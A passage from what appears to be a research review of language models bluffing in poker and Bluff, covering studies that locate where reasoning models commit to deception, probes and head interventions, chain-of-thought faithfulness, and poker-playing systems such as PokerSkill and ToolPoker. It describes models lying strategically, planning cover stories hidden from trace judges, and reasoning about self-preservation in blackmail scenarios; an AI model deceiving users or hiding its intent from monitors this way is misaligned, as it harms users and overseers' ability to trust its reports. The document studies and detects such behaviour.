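A difference between play with and without memory is weak evidence that an agent adapts to its opponent, because adding a hundred past hands to the prompt can change its play in other ways. The prompt becomes much longer, the rules are further from the decision, and the prompt includes a long list of the model's own earlier moves, which it may simply continue. Kingston and colleagues found that even a change of wording was enough to make a model start or stop responding to its own cards.

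The control that would settle the matter is a history of the same length from a different opponent, presented as if it came from the current one. In Kuhn poker, the experimenter could give a first player the jack and vary only the past hands:

| Past hands in the prompt | If the model adapts, it bets the jack | If only the length matters, it bets the jack |
|---|---|---|
| None | at its usual rate | at its usual rate |
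| 100 hands against an opponent who folds every queen | more often | at some new rate |
| 100 hands against an opponent who calls with every queen | less often | at the same new rate |

The model's past moves should follow the same strategy in both sets of recorded hands, so that copying them would not produce a difference. With 50 different histories of each kind and one decision per history, the difference between the betting rates would have a standard error of at most 10 percentage points. A model that adapted fully would go from always betting the jack to never betting it, a change of 100 points, so even this small test would detect much weaker adaptation.

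Testing whether saved notes help an agent requires a separate control, because writing about an opponent may improve a model's play even if it never sees the notes again. Lin and Hou propose prompting agents to reflect on their opponents without letting them keep what they write. If those agents played as well as agents with a permanent file of notes, the benefit would come from reflection and not from memory.

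## Finding the point in the reasoning where a model decides to bluff

Counting a model's false claims shows that it misled its opponents, but not when or why it decided to. Its reasoning trace often contains a sentence that reads like a decision, but the model may have settled on the lie well before writing that sentence, or may write it and then do something else. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava use a method they call counterfactual localisation, which measures how each sentence changes what the model goes on to do, rather than relying on the sentence's content.

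### Resampling the trace

The researchers first run the model many times from the same game state. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may play honestly on some runs and lie on others. If both happen, the researchers keep one honest trace and one deceptive trace.

They then cut a trace after a particular sentence and have the model continue from there 50 times. The deception rate at that cut is the share of continuations that end in a deceptive move. Suppose the rate is 30 per cent after the model writes "I have no fives", 34 per cent after "The pile is small" and 82 per cent after "I could play the seven and call it a five". Most of the increase comes from the third sentence, regardless of the reasons the model gives before or after it.

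A commitment point is a sentence that raises the deception rate by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations, a rate near one half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or 0.071. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(0.071² + 0.071²), or 0.10, so the 0.3 threshold is three standard errors. If the true rate did not change, a rise that large would occur by chance about once in 700 comparisons. Merrill and Srivastava test about 15 cuts per trace, so perhaps 2 per cent of traces would show a false commitment point.

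In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled maths reasoning in a similar way and warn that running an ordinary significance test at every step gives many false positives in long traces. The high threshold mostly avoids this, but it does not reliably separate large jumps from medium-sized ones. A true rise of 0.2 will measure above 0.3 about one time in seven, and most of the changes in the data are medium-sized.

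Testing every sentence would take a lot of compute, because the average Bluff trace has between 44 and 107 sentences, depending on the model. The researchers therefore run a binary search for the earliest cut at which the deception rate exceeds one half. They then make eight more rounds of cuts, each time inside the interval where the deception rate rises most steeply. This method can miss a second jump elsewhere in the trace.

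To check that 50 continuations are enough, the researchers took 100 short Bluff traces and tested every sentence with 100 continuations. Random subsets of 50 recovered 94 per cent of the large jumps to within one sentence. The subsets came from the same 100 continuations they were compared with, so the true accuracy is somewhat lower. The paper gives the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0.5 in another, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

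### The Bluff game and its label

The Bluff prompt lists the last four turns, the required rank, the size of the pile, the opponent's card count and the model's own hand. In the printed example, the required rank is five and the model holds two fours, a seven, a nine and an eleven, so it must either pass or lie. Passing is safe, since an opponent who challenges a pass picks up the pile, but it brings the model no closer to emptying its hand.

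Merrill and Srivastava emphasise that they never prompt a model to deceive. But their prompt names the game and defines which plays count as lying, which makes clear that lying is allowed, as in Imran's Coup games.

The label depends only on whether the cards match the announced rank, so it counts a play as a lie even if the model misread its hand. The model also has to identify cards by their position in its hand. If it counts from one and the program counts from zero, a play it intended to be honest can be labeled a lie.

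A miscount can create a commitment point. If a model with one five writes "I have two fives" and then plays two cards as fives, the deception rate will jump at that sentence, though the model never planned to mislead anyone. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record actions, not intent. An experimenter could catch many such cases by reading the sentence at each jump and checking any claim about the hand against the log.

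The other four settings are a maze guide who earns more by sending an explorer the long way, an investment adviser who earns the highest commission on the worst product, a used-car seller who can hide defects, and a job candidate who can invent a better offer.

### Where the commitment points fall

The researchers collected about 2,500 deceptive and 2,500 honest traces from each of four models in each setting. Across all five settings, the share of deceptive traces with a commitment point ranged from 16.0 per cent for gpt-oss 20B to 58.2 per cent for R1-Distill Qwen-7B. On average, the first commitment point came 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the trace. The table gives the figures for Bluff alone. It also gives figures for the equivalent point in honest traces, where the deception rate falls by more than 0.3.

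| Model | Deceptive traces with a commitment point | Average position | Honest traces with a large fall | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44.4% | 67% | 18.5% | 74% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 38.6% | 73% | 12.7% | 76% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 63% | 10.9% | 73% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 39.1% | 55% | 49.0% | 66% |

In one Bluff trace, the model was still comparing tactics when it wrote "So waiting longer before revealing may be beneficial." The deception rate rose sharply at the next sentence, where the model began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is" and chose a deceptive play.

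Most deceptive Bluff traces had no such sentence. In some, the deception rate may have climbed in small steps. Du and colleagues found this pattern in maths, where a small reasoning model reached its wrong answers gradually in 59 per cent of cases and suddenly in 24 per cent. In others, the rate may have been high from the start. If a model lies on 80 per cent of runs from a given state, its rate starts at 0.8 and cannot rise by 0.3 unless it falls first.

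A high starting rate could also explain the odd results for gpt-oss 20B. Over all five settings, only 16.0 per cent of its deceptive traces had a commitment point, but 71.0 per cent of its honest traces had a large fall. A model that usually lies in the chosen states would produce this pattern, because its deception rate starts high and can fall much further than it can rise. The dataset keeps one trace of each kind from every state, so it does not show how often the model lies there. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to which model decides most suddenly.

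The finding that the model commits late is also limited to states where it lies on some runs and is honest on others. A state where it lies on every run has no honest trace, so the dataset excludes it.

Merrill and Srivastava also had people read the traces, in two studies with 100 examples and five raters per example. In the first, raters read a snippet that either stopped just before the commitment point or included it, then predicted the model's move. By majority vote, they predicted deception for 26.1 per cent of the shorter snippets and 78.7 per cent of the longer ones. Nearly all the other answers were "unclear". Every trace in this study ended in deception, so we can't tell from it how often raters would have suspected an honest model.

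In the second study, raters marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. In about a third of responses, they said no decision was clear yet. When the majority chose a sentence, it was the detected commitment point 96.8 per cent of the time. Individual raters matched it in 63 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The commitment points are mostly places where a reader would also see a decision, at least among the sharp jumps the researchers chose to show.

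### Predicting a commitment point

If something in the text or inside the model reliably marked a commitment point, a program could stop the model there without sampling thousands of continuations. Merrill and Srivastava trained predictors on four settings and tested them on the fifth. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a real commitment point above another sentence boundary, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

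Predictors that used only the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54. The words common at commitment points also change with the setting, with "lying" common in Bluff and "commission" and "risk" common in the investment setting. A filter designed to catch suspicious words in card games would therefore be little use in other settings.

Predictors based on attention worked better. As a model writes each word, its attention determines how much it draws on each earlier word. The researchers measured how much attention went to the current sentence compared with earlier ones, how concentrated it was, and how sharply these quantities changed between sentences. Predictors using all of these measures scored 0.64 to 0.73, those using the model's final-layer activations scored 0.65 to 0.71, and those combining the two scored 0.70 to 0.76. In Bluff, the model tended to attend more to the current sentence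 and less to the three before it when writing a commitment sentence than when writing the preceding sentences.

Some of the signal carries over between settings, but these scores are too low for a useful alarm. A score of 0.73 means the predictor gets about one comparison in four wrong. Commitment points are also rare, at most a few in every hundred boundaries tested, so most alarms would be false.

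Du and colleagues give an example of why a model's words are a poor guide to where it makes a decision. While solving a geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second, which led it to a wrong sign in one point's coordinates, raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

### Replacing the output of attention heads

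A model computes attention in hundreds or thousands of components called heads. To test whether some heads contribute to deception, Merrill and Srivastava took the text before a commitment point and paired it with a deceptive continuation and an honest one. They ran the model on the deceptive continuation but replaced the output of selected heads with their output from the honest one. They then measured how much this lowered the average probability the model gave to each token of the deceptive continuation.

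They used Bluff to choose the smallest set of heads that cut this probability by at least half, then tested the same heads on new Bluff traces and in the other settings. As a control, they replaced the heads' output with what the same heads produced on unrelated deceptive sentences. The table shows the reduction in each case.

| Model | Heads replaced | Bluff, honest source | Bluff, unrelated lies | Other settings, honest source | Other settings, unrelated lies |
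|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 32.5% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 34.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 67.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

For the two Qwen models, the honest source worked much better than unrelated lies, especially outside Bluff. For gpt-oss 20B, most of the effect seems to come from disturbing the heads in any way, since outside Bluff even pushing them in a direction associated with deception cut the probability by 51 per cent. The model's 77.3 per cent reduction is the largest in the table, but it is weak evidence that these heads handle deception in particular.

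This test also measures only the probability of one exact sentence, not how often a model deceives. A model that becomes less likely to write that sentence could still tell the same lie in other words.

A smaller test did measure the deception rate. The researchers took ten points per setting where R1-Distill Qwen-7B was about to commit and usually went on to deceive. They shifted the activations of its 32 selected heads towards honesty while it wrote the next 50 tokens, then let it finish normally. In this one model, the average deception rate fell modestly, from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent, with some reduction in every setting.

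### Whether the written reasoning causes the move

Researchers often use reasoning traces as evidence of intent. In Poker Arena, Singla and colleagues had a language model read each trace to judge whether a bet with a weak hand was a deliberate bluff, and this judgment made up a quarter of the bluffing score. The judgment is meaningful only if the trace describes what led to the bet.

Some evidence suggests that models decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models choose to call a tool, such as a function that changes the volume. A simple probe of the activations predicted the choice before the model wrote any reasoning, with scores above 0.9 on the same scale as before. The researchers then steered the activations towards calling a tool. One model, asked to play a song when its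 only tool was a volume control, reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. When steering changed the decision, the models often invented facts or dismissed an obvious obstacle.

This is good evidence that a model can rationalise in its trace, but weaker evidence that the decision was final before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models throughout their replies, so the steering could have taken effect at any stage. A probe can also detect an answer that the model has not settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option in a reasoning puzzle that it went on to solve. The probe identified the option the model was about to name 97 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and probe, the final answer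 was easier to read than the next option, so the problem does not affect every probe.

Other experiments show that reasoning influences the model's action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The model then assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used gpt-oss 20B, one of the models in the Bluff experiment. A probe correctly predicted the model's next action 41.5 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model's decision to intervene or stay silent became readable only near the end of its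 reasoning.

The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss 120B had often settled on an answer to easy recall questions long before it appeared in their reasoning. On hard science questions, they settled on an answer more gradually, as they reasoned. Similarly, when a model has no five in its hand and the pile is small, lying may be an easy choice, and the model may then write several paragraphs of reasoning that don't change its decision.

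Resampling addresses this worry. A model's internal state after a stretch of text depends only on that text, so each new continuation starts from the same state as the original. If the lie were already determined at the cut, almost all continuations from there would end in a lie, even if the text sounded undecided. So if the share of continuations ending in a lie rises from 0.3 before a sentence to 0.8 after it, the outcome was open before the sentence and much less open afterward. This holds even if the reasons given in the trace are false.

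However, a jump does not show why the model chose to lie. If two options are equally attractive, the commitment point may just be where a random choice of words selected one of them. The reasons that made lying attractive could appear much earlier in the trace or in the prompt.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reason that a model states affects its decision. The paper studies scenarios in which models blackmail someone, and the reasoning traces often mention self-preservation. The researchers removed such a sentence, resampled from that point, and kept only continuations in which the idea never came back. The models' decisions hardly changed. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, which fits the earlier finding in *Thought Anchors* (2025) that planning sentences influence answers more than calculations or recalled facts do. In Bluff,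 the same test could show whether the thought "my opponent rarely challenges" influences a model's decision to lie.

The way researchers edit a trace affects the result. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven leading models and found that the answer did not change in about a fifth of trials. But Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had much less effect than sentences the model itself produced at that point. A model may ignore or correct text that does not fit, so inserted errors could make the reasoning look less important than it is.

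An influence can also affect a model's answer without appearing in the text or causing a sudden jump in the answer's probability. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied increasingly long portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, as if the hint had slightly biased many steps. The wish to win a card game could bias a model's reasoning in the same way, and a search for commitment points would miss it.

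Even a reasoning trace that causes the move can be hard to interpret. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one trace in which the model openly plans a cover story and another in which it presents the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A judge looking for deceptive intent would catch the first but could easily miss the second. A safer way to identify a bluff is to combine the judge's reading with resampling and a check that the model read its cards correctly.

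### Small open models

All four models in the Bluff experiment are small and open, with 7 to about 20 billion parameters, and three of them learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models may decide earlier. Boppana and colleagues found that, in the DeepSeek-R1 family, the larger the model, the more accurately they could read its final answer to general-knowledge questions at the start of its reasoning. If that also holds for card games, larger models' traces would have fewer commitment points, because their choices would more often follow directly from the prompt.

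Running the test on more models takes a lot of computation but is feasible for a single game. Producing the full dataset took 24 graphics processors about six weeks and used about 91.5 billion tokens. At the same average length, 100 Bluff traces with 15 cuts each would need 75,000 continuations, or about 75 million tokens. Access is a greater obstacle, because many of the leading companies' models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so outside researchers cannot cut the original trace after a sentence and continue from there.

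## Improving play with rules, solvers and training

A developer can help a language model play better poker by putting expert rules in its prompt, letting it consult a solver, or training it further. All three methods have improved scores, but a score measures the whole system. Knowing how well the added part plays by itself helps show how much of a gain comes from the model.

### Rules in the prompt

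In PokerSkill, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues place an ordinary program between the game and the model. They think models have learned the principles of good poker but often apply the wrong one to a given hand.

The first part of the program, the context engine, uses fixed rules rather than a language model to turn the cards, betting, stacks and order of play into labels such as "strong draw" (a hand with a good chance of becoming a straight or a flush). The language model therefore doesn't have to work out what it holds.

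The labels then select advice from a skill library written by experienced poker players on the team. The library covers 12 situations before the flop, about 60 later betting sequences and 23 classes of hand. The model sees only the entries that fit the current decision. Entries for play before the flop are tables of how often to raise, call or fold each hand, while those for the river include advice on when to bluff.

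The last part limits what the model may do. Each class of hand has an attack budget for betting and a defence budget for calling. In an ordinary pot, a player who has paired the highest card on the board and holds the best possible side card starts with an attack budget of 3 and a defence budget of 4. A bet of three quarters of the pot uses 1, and larger bets use more. A worthless hand has a defence budget of zero, so the model must fold it to any bet. The program combines the remaining budget with other rules to list the permitted moves, and the model picks one.

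Sometimes the list of permitted moves has only one entry. In a hand that Li and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs and had raised before the flop. The flop gave it a straight draw, and the only permitted move was a bet of a quarter of the pot. On the turn, the attack budget was binding and large enough for another bet, according to the prompt, but the list contained only a check, so the model checked. By the river the hand was worthless, and the model could choose a large bluff, a small bet or a check. It bluffed 21 big blinds into a pot of 28. It explained that a check would almost always lose and that the opponent's earlier check suggested weakness, but both points were already in the prompt.

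Each system played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, with the same luck adjustment as in the benchmark described earlier. The table gives the results in bb/100.

| Player | Plain prompt | With PokerSkill | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 12.4 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 8.3 ± 7.0 |
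| Rules with no model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

The paper describes its ± figures as one standard error in one place and as 95 per cent intervals in another. The table above uses the first, more cautious reading. On that reading, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a little over two standard errors, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 could be luck. The average improvement of 9.4 bb/100 is three standard errors, so PokerSkill very probably helps.

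The bottom row shows the results with no language model, when the program always made the first move on its list. It lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and less than either Claude model with a plain prompt. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill did better than the rules alone by 7.5 bb/100, or 2.6 standard errors, so its own choices probably contributed. With PokerSkill, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the rules by only 5.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.5, both within the margin of error, so most of the Claude models' improvement might have come from following the list.

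Always taking the first move on the list is also a crude way to use the rules. A program that chose from the list at random might do better, and comparing the model with it would be a fairer test of what the model adds. Another useful test would give the model the labels and the advice but let it make any legal move. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the model's judgement.

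### Whether PokerSkill is expert-level

The paper's title claims that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. The main evidence is that all three models with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard AI than the former champion program Slumbot, which lost 19.4 bb/100. But the rules with no model also lost less than Slumbot, and so did GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt, so by this standard GPT-5.5 was already an expert without PokerSkill. No human experts took part, and nobody has published how much one would lose to the same opponent under the same conditions. The claim is therefore unproven, though a loss of 5.7 bb/100 to such a strong program is a good result.

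The description "without solvers" is accurate only during play, because the players who wrote the library had studied solver strategies for years and their pre-flop tables list equilibrium frequencies.

The river advice also mistakes a ratio for a proportion. One line gives the proportion of bluffs in a player's betting range as the bet divided by the sum of the pot and the bet, but this formula gives the ratio of bluffs to good hands. For the bet of 21 into 28, it gives 21/49, or 43 per cent. An opponent with a hand that beats only bluffs risks 21 to win 49, so calling breaks even when bluffs make up 21/70 of the range, or 30 per cent. A player who followed the line literally would lose an average of 9 big blinds each time such an opponent called. Another line in the same prompt correctly recommends two good hands for every bluff with a pot-sized bet, so the model receives two incompatible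 rules.

The benchmark would hardly detect a model following the wrong one, because GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to an opponent who bluffs too often. A human expert probably would adjust, and could also read the library, since the researchers have released the code.

### A solver as a tool

ToolPoker, which Lin, Dai and colleagues published in February 2026, gives Qwen2.5 7B access to a solver during play. The model begins its reasoning, sends the game state to the tool, reads the reply, then finishes its reasoning and names a move. A single request returns the solver's move, the hand's chance of winning and the likely hands of each player. The researchers chose a single request because calling several tools in turn gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

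The model's training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5 mini wrote explanations of about 5,000 of a solver's decisions in the style of a professional. A program then inserted a request to the tool and the tool's reply into each explanation, and the model learned to imitate the results. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 400,000 decisions recorded while a solver played against a random opponent. The model earned one point for choosing the solver's move and lost one for any other. It also earned rewards for using the right format and for requests that ran without an error.

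The table shows the average number of chips won over 100 games against each of four conventional programs.

| Player | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | −73 | −122 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained without the tool | −45 | −78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with ToolPoker | +7 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained | +14 | −47 |

ToolPoker's improvement over the untrained model is too large to be luck. In Leduc hold'em, however, the standard error of these averages is about 20 chips, so ToolPoker did not do measurably better than GPT-4.1-mini, which had no solver or poker training. Lin and colleagues call ToolPoker's play state of the art, but they left GPT-4.1-mini out of that comparison. In limit hold'em, ToolPoker did much better than every untrained model they tested.

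When the solver supplies the move, the model does not need to add anything to the play. ToolPoker won 11.5, 18 and 1 chips from the three Leduc opponents that were not solvers. In the Suspicion-Agent experiment, a CFR+ solver playing alone won 21, 8 and 15 chips from programs of the same three types. Luck could easily account for the differences. The model can also make the play worse. Lin and colleagues found that it sometimes described the cards to the solver incorrectly, and sometimes received the right move but made a different one.

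Access to a solver was not enough unless the model also learned to follow its recommendations. When the researchers removed the reward for matching the solver's move but left the solver available, the model lost 55 to 72 chips to each of three opponents, much as it had before any training.

ToolPoker also explains its moves, and a judge gave its reasoning in Leduc hold'em nearly full marks for its use of game theory, factual accuracy and consistency with the move. These explanations could help someone learning poker, but the model writes much of them after seeing the answer, so they are not evidence of how it would reason about a bluff without help.

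### Training on the moves of experts and solvers

Training builds the skill into the model, so it needs no help during play. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on solver decisions. Their best model scored much higher than GPT-4 on their benchmark but lost to it in head-to-head play.

In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play Spin & Go, a fast three-player tournament in which everyone starts with 25 big blinds. The first stage used 320,000 decisions that Maugin made as a professional player between 2018 and 2020. The second used 270,000 hands from a solver, mixed with 50,000 examples from the first stage so that the model would not forget what it had learned. Each stage took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

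The final model chose the solver's move in 78 per cent of test decisions, counting bets within half a big blind of the solver's as matches. It beat the version from the first stage by 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a 95 per cent margin of ±7.2, so training on the solver hands improved its play.

The paper's best-known result is a win of 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100 against Slumbot over 30,000 hands, an interval that begins just above zero. The first-stage version of the model achieved this, not the final one, and it had help from a rule Maugin and Cazenave added that replaced every all-in bet with a smaller one. Slumbot plays with 200 big blinds, and before the rule was added the model lost heavily because it kept going all-in, which is often right with 25 big blinds or fewer. The model had learned good moves for short stacks but not when to stop using them, and a reader of its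 logs might have mistaken those all-in bets for reckless bluffs.

The choice of training examples also affects whether a model learns to mix its moves, and human examples can teach it how often to bluff. Suppose a professional raises a certain hand 70 per cent of the time and calls with it otherwise. A model that learns to predict these choices can give raising a probability of 70 per cent, and it will raise as often as the professional does if the program picks its move according to those probabilities.

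SpinGPT's second training stage works against mixed strategies, because it counts only the solver's most valuable move as correct. With the jack in Kuhn poker, for example, bluffing and checking are worth the same at equilibrium, so a tiny rounding error in the solver would decide which one the model learned to prefer. The model could then always bluff or never bluff.

The paper gives the wrong full name for ORPO, its second-stage method. The description fits odds ratio preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, but the paper names an unrelated method with the same initials.

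### Self-play in small games

In self-play, a model learns from games against itself and needs no expert examples. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B this way on Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train several models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a negotiation game.

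In both systems, one model plays both seats, and training makes its replies more likely if they led to a better result than the average for that seat. Each seat needs its own average because the first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play, so a single average would make that player's good moves look slightly bad. When Liu and colleagues didn't use separate averages, their model gradually stopped writing any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

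Yuan and colleagues tested their models over 1,000 games against each opponent, which was either an equilibrium strategy or a program that searches ahead. On their normalised scale, the model trained only on Kuhn poker averaged 63 across both seats in Leduc hold'em, which it had never played in training. The tic-tac-toe model scored 43 and the Hanabi model 46. Training on the smaller poker game evidently helped the model play the larger one. The model trained on all three games improved on the original model by 28.7 per cent in Leduc.

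Self-play was important. A second model, trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert, scored slightly lower in that game and zero in each of the other five. Scoring zero even in tic-tac-toe suggests that it could no longer produce usable moves, rather than that it chose poor ones. Training against a fixed equilibrium opponent is also a bad way to learn bluffing, because the model gets the same average result whether it bets every jack or none.

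The reward can undo this advantage of self-play. Yuan and colleagues based the reward on the chips the model won, but Liu and colleagues based it only on whether the model won, drew or lost. If a game is a single hand of Kuhn poker, bluffing with the jack and getting called is no worse under Liu's reward than checking and losing. Calling with a queen is also no worse than folding, since folding loses the hand. The model would then have no reason to bluff at the equilibrium rate for chips. If a game lasts several hands and the player with more chips wins, the number of chips won or lost in each hand matters again, but the best bluffing rate depends on the score.

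Self-play can also fail. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate the professional-style explanations, without the tool, and then had it play Leduc hold'em against itself. It did worse than the untrained model against all seven opponents they both faced, by an average of 33 chips per 100 games. Although it played worse, its score for game-theoretic reasoning doubled, from 0.95 to 1.89 out of 2, while its score for correct facts hardly changed.

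A reward based on a solver's evaluation of each move worked better. In Leduc, the model trained with that reward after the imitation stage lost an average of 45 chips to the conventional programs, compared with 112 for the self-play version. This model is in the second row of the ToolPoker table. The paper says the same reward didn't help in Leduc without the imitation stage, but the loss it cites, 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini, is listed in the full results for the self-play version. The model trained with the solver-based reward alone won 2.5 chips against GPT-4.1-mini.

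### What carries over to other tasks

Both self-play groups also tested their models on maths, science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives average scores in per cent. The groups used different sets of questions, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Training | SPIRAL, from Qwen3-4B-Base | MARSHAL, from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 60.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4 | 61.4 |
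| Self-play on three games | 44.5 | 62.8 |
| Imitating a larger model's Kuhn games | 37.4 | – |

Training on Kuhn poker raised scores by 9.4 points in SPIRAL but by less than one in MARSHAL. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. SPIRAL started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason at length, while MARSHAL started with Qwen3-4B, which had. So some of SPIRAL's gain may come from the model learning to write out its reasoning and answer in the requested form, which almost any rewarded task might teach. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from SPIRAL's three games. Liu and colleagues instead emphasise habits that they found in both the games and the maths, such as calculating expected values and working through cases.

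The gains in MARSHAL were larger when several copies of the model worked on a question together. The model trained on Kuhn poker gained 2.1 points when the copies debated and 2.4 when they cooperated. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for collaboration. But the Kuhn model did as well as the Hanabi model in the cooperative system, which counts against that conclusion. The largest reported gain, 10 points on a maths competition, was three more correct answers out of 30.

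These tests measure whether a model's answers are correct, not whether the model is honest. A model could score higher on all of them and also change in how willing it is to mislead users. MARSHAL's released models would allow a fairly clean test of this. An experimenter could give the same honesty questions to the original Qwen3-4B, the Kuhn poker model and the tic-tac-toe model. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, so players have nothing to bluff about. If only the Kuhn model became less honest, bluffing would be the likely cause, whereas a change in both trained models would point to self-play or competition in general.

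### Which faults each method can fix

A language model agent can make a bad poker move because it misreads the cards, applies the wrong principle, lacks a necessary calculation, or fails to mix its moves in the right proportions. Rules, solvers and training address different causes.

| Method | Misread cards | Wrong principle | Missing calculation | Poor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokerSkill | a program labels the hand | advice and limits fit the situation | partly, through budgets and bet sizes | frequencies before the flop only |
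| ToolPoker | not fixed, and a misreading misleads the solver | the solver chooses the move | the solver does it | only if the tool picks moves at random in the right proportions |
| Training on recorded moves | may improve with practice | good in familiar situations, unreliable in others | the model learns an approximation | possible from human choices, but not from a single "correct" move |
| Self-play | may improve with practice | the model learns from results | the model learns an approximation | predictable play gets punished, but the strategy may never settle |

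The last entry reflects a general difficulty with self-play, in which the strategies keep changing in response to each other. A CFR solver averages them over time, but a language model finishes self-play with only its latest strategy, which may bluff too much or too little depending on when training stopped.

A developer who only wants to win can use a program to read the cards, a solver to choose the move and a random-number generator to randomize between moves, which leaves the language model almost nothing to decide. An experimenter studying how the model itself bluffs should correct only the faults unrelated to strategy. A program can state the model's hand in words and supply a fresh random number for each decision, while leaving the model free to choose any legal move.

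## What bluffing in games shows about deception outside them

A survey of how AI systems mislead people, *AI Deception* (2025), lists bluffing in Texas hold'em alongside flattering users and hiding abilities during tests. Behind such lists is an argument in four steps:

1. A model makes false claims about facts that only it knows.
2. It makes them in order to mislead someone.
3. It is therefore able to deceive.
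4. It may therefore deceive the people who use it.

All six models in Imran's Coup games made false claims, which is solid evidence that models make such claims. The rest of the argument needs separate evidence.

### Whether models mean to mislead

A false claim can come from a misread card, or from a habit the model picked up from text about poker. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish such habits from tactical deception, which is acting to influence another's beliefs. A dog shows a habit, in their example, when it whines at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. They count a poker bluff as tactical because the player would act differently if they expected a different reaction from the opponent. To tell the two apart, they suggest changing the situation and checking whether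 the deception changes with it.

Taylor and Bergen (2025) ran this kind of test on 18 models in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* Each model played matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model made its choice and then sent the other player a message in its own words. Human raters and GPT-4o mini labelled which choice each message claimed. In one version the other player chose after reading the message, and in another they had already chosen, so a lie could not change the outcome. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often when the other player had yet to choose.

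Whether those models lied therefore depended partly on whether lying could work. Taylor and Bergen claim no more than that, and stress that their results do not show conscious or intentional scheming. The highest rates of misstatement were only about 50 per cent. A listener who knows that a message is false half the time learns nothing from it, so it can mislead only someone who trusts it.

Researchers can also ask for the model's plan in advance. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down the move it intended and the move it would announce. The agents then made their announcements, saw everyone else's, and acted. A program compared the plan, the announcement and the move, so nobody had to judge the wording.

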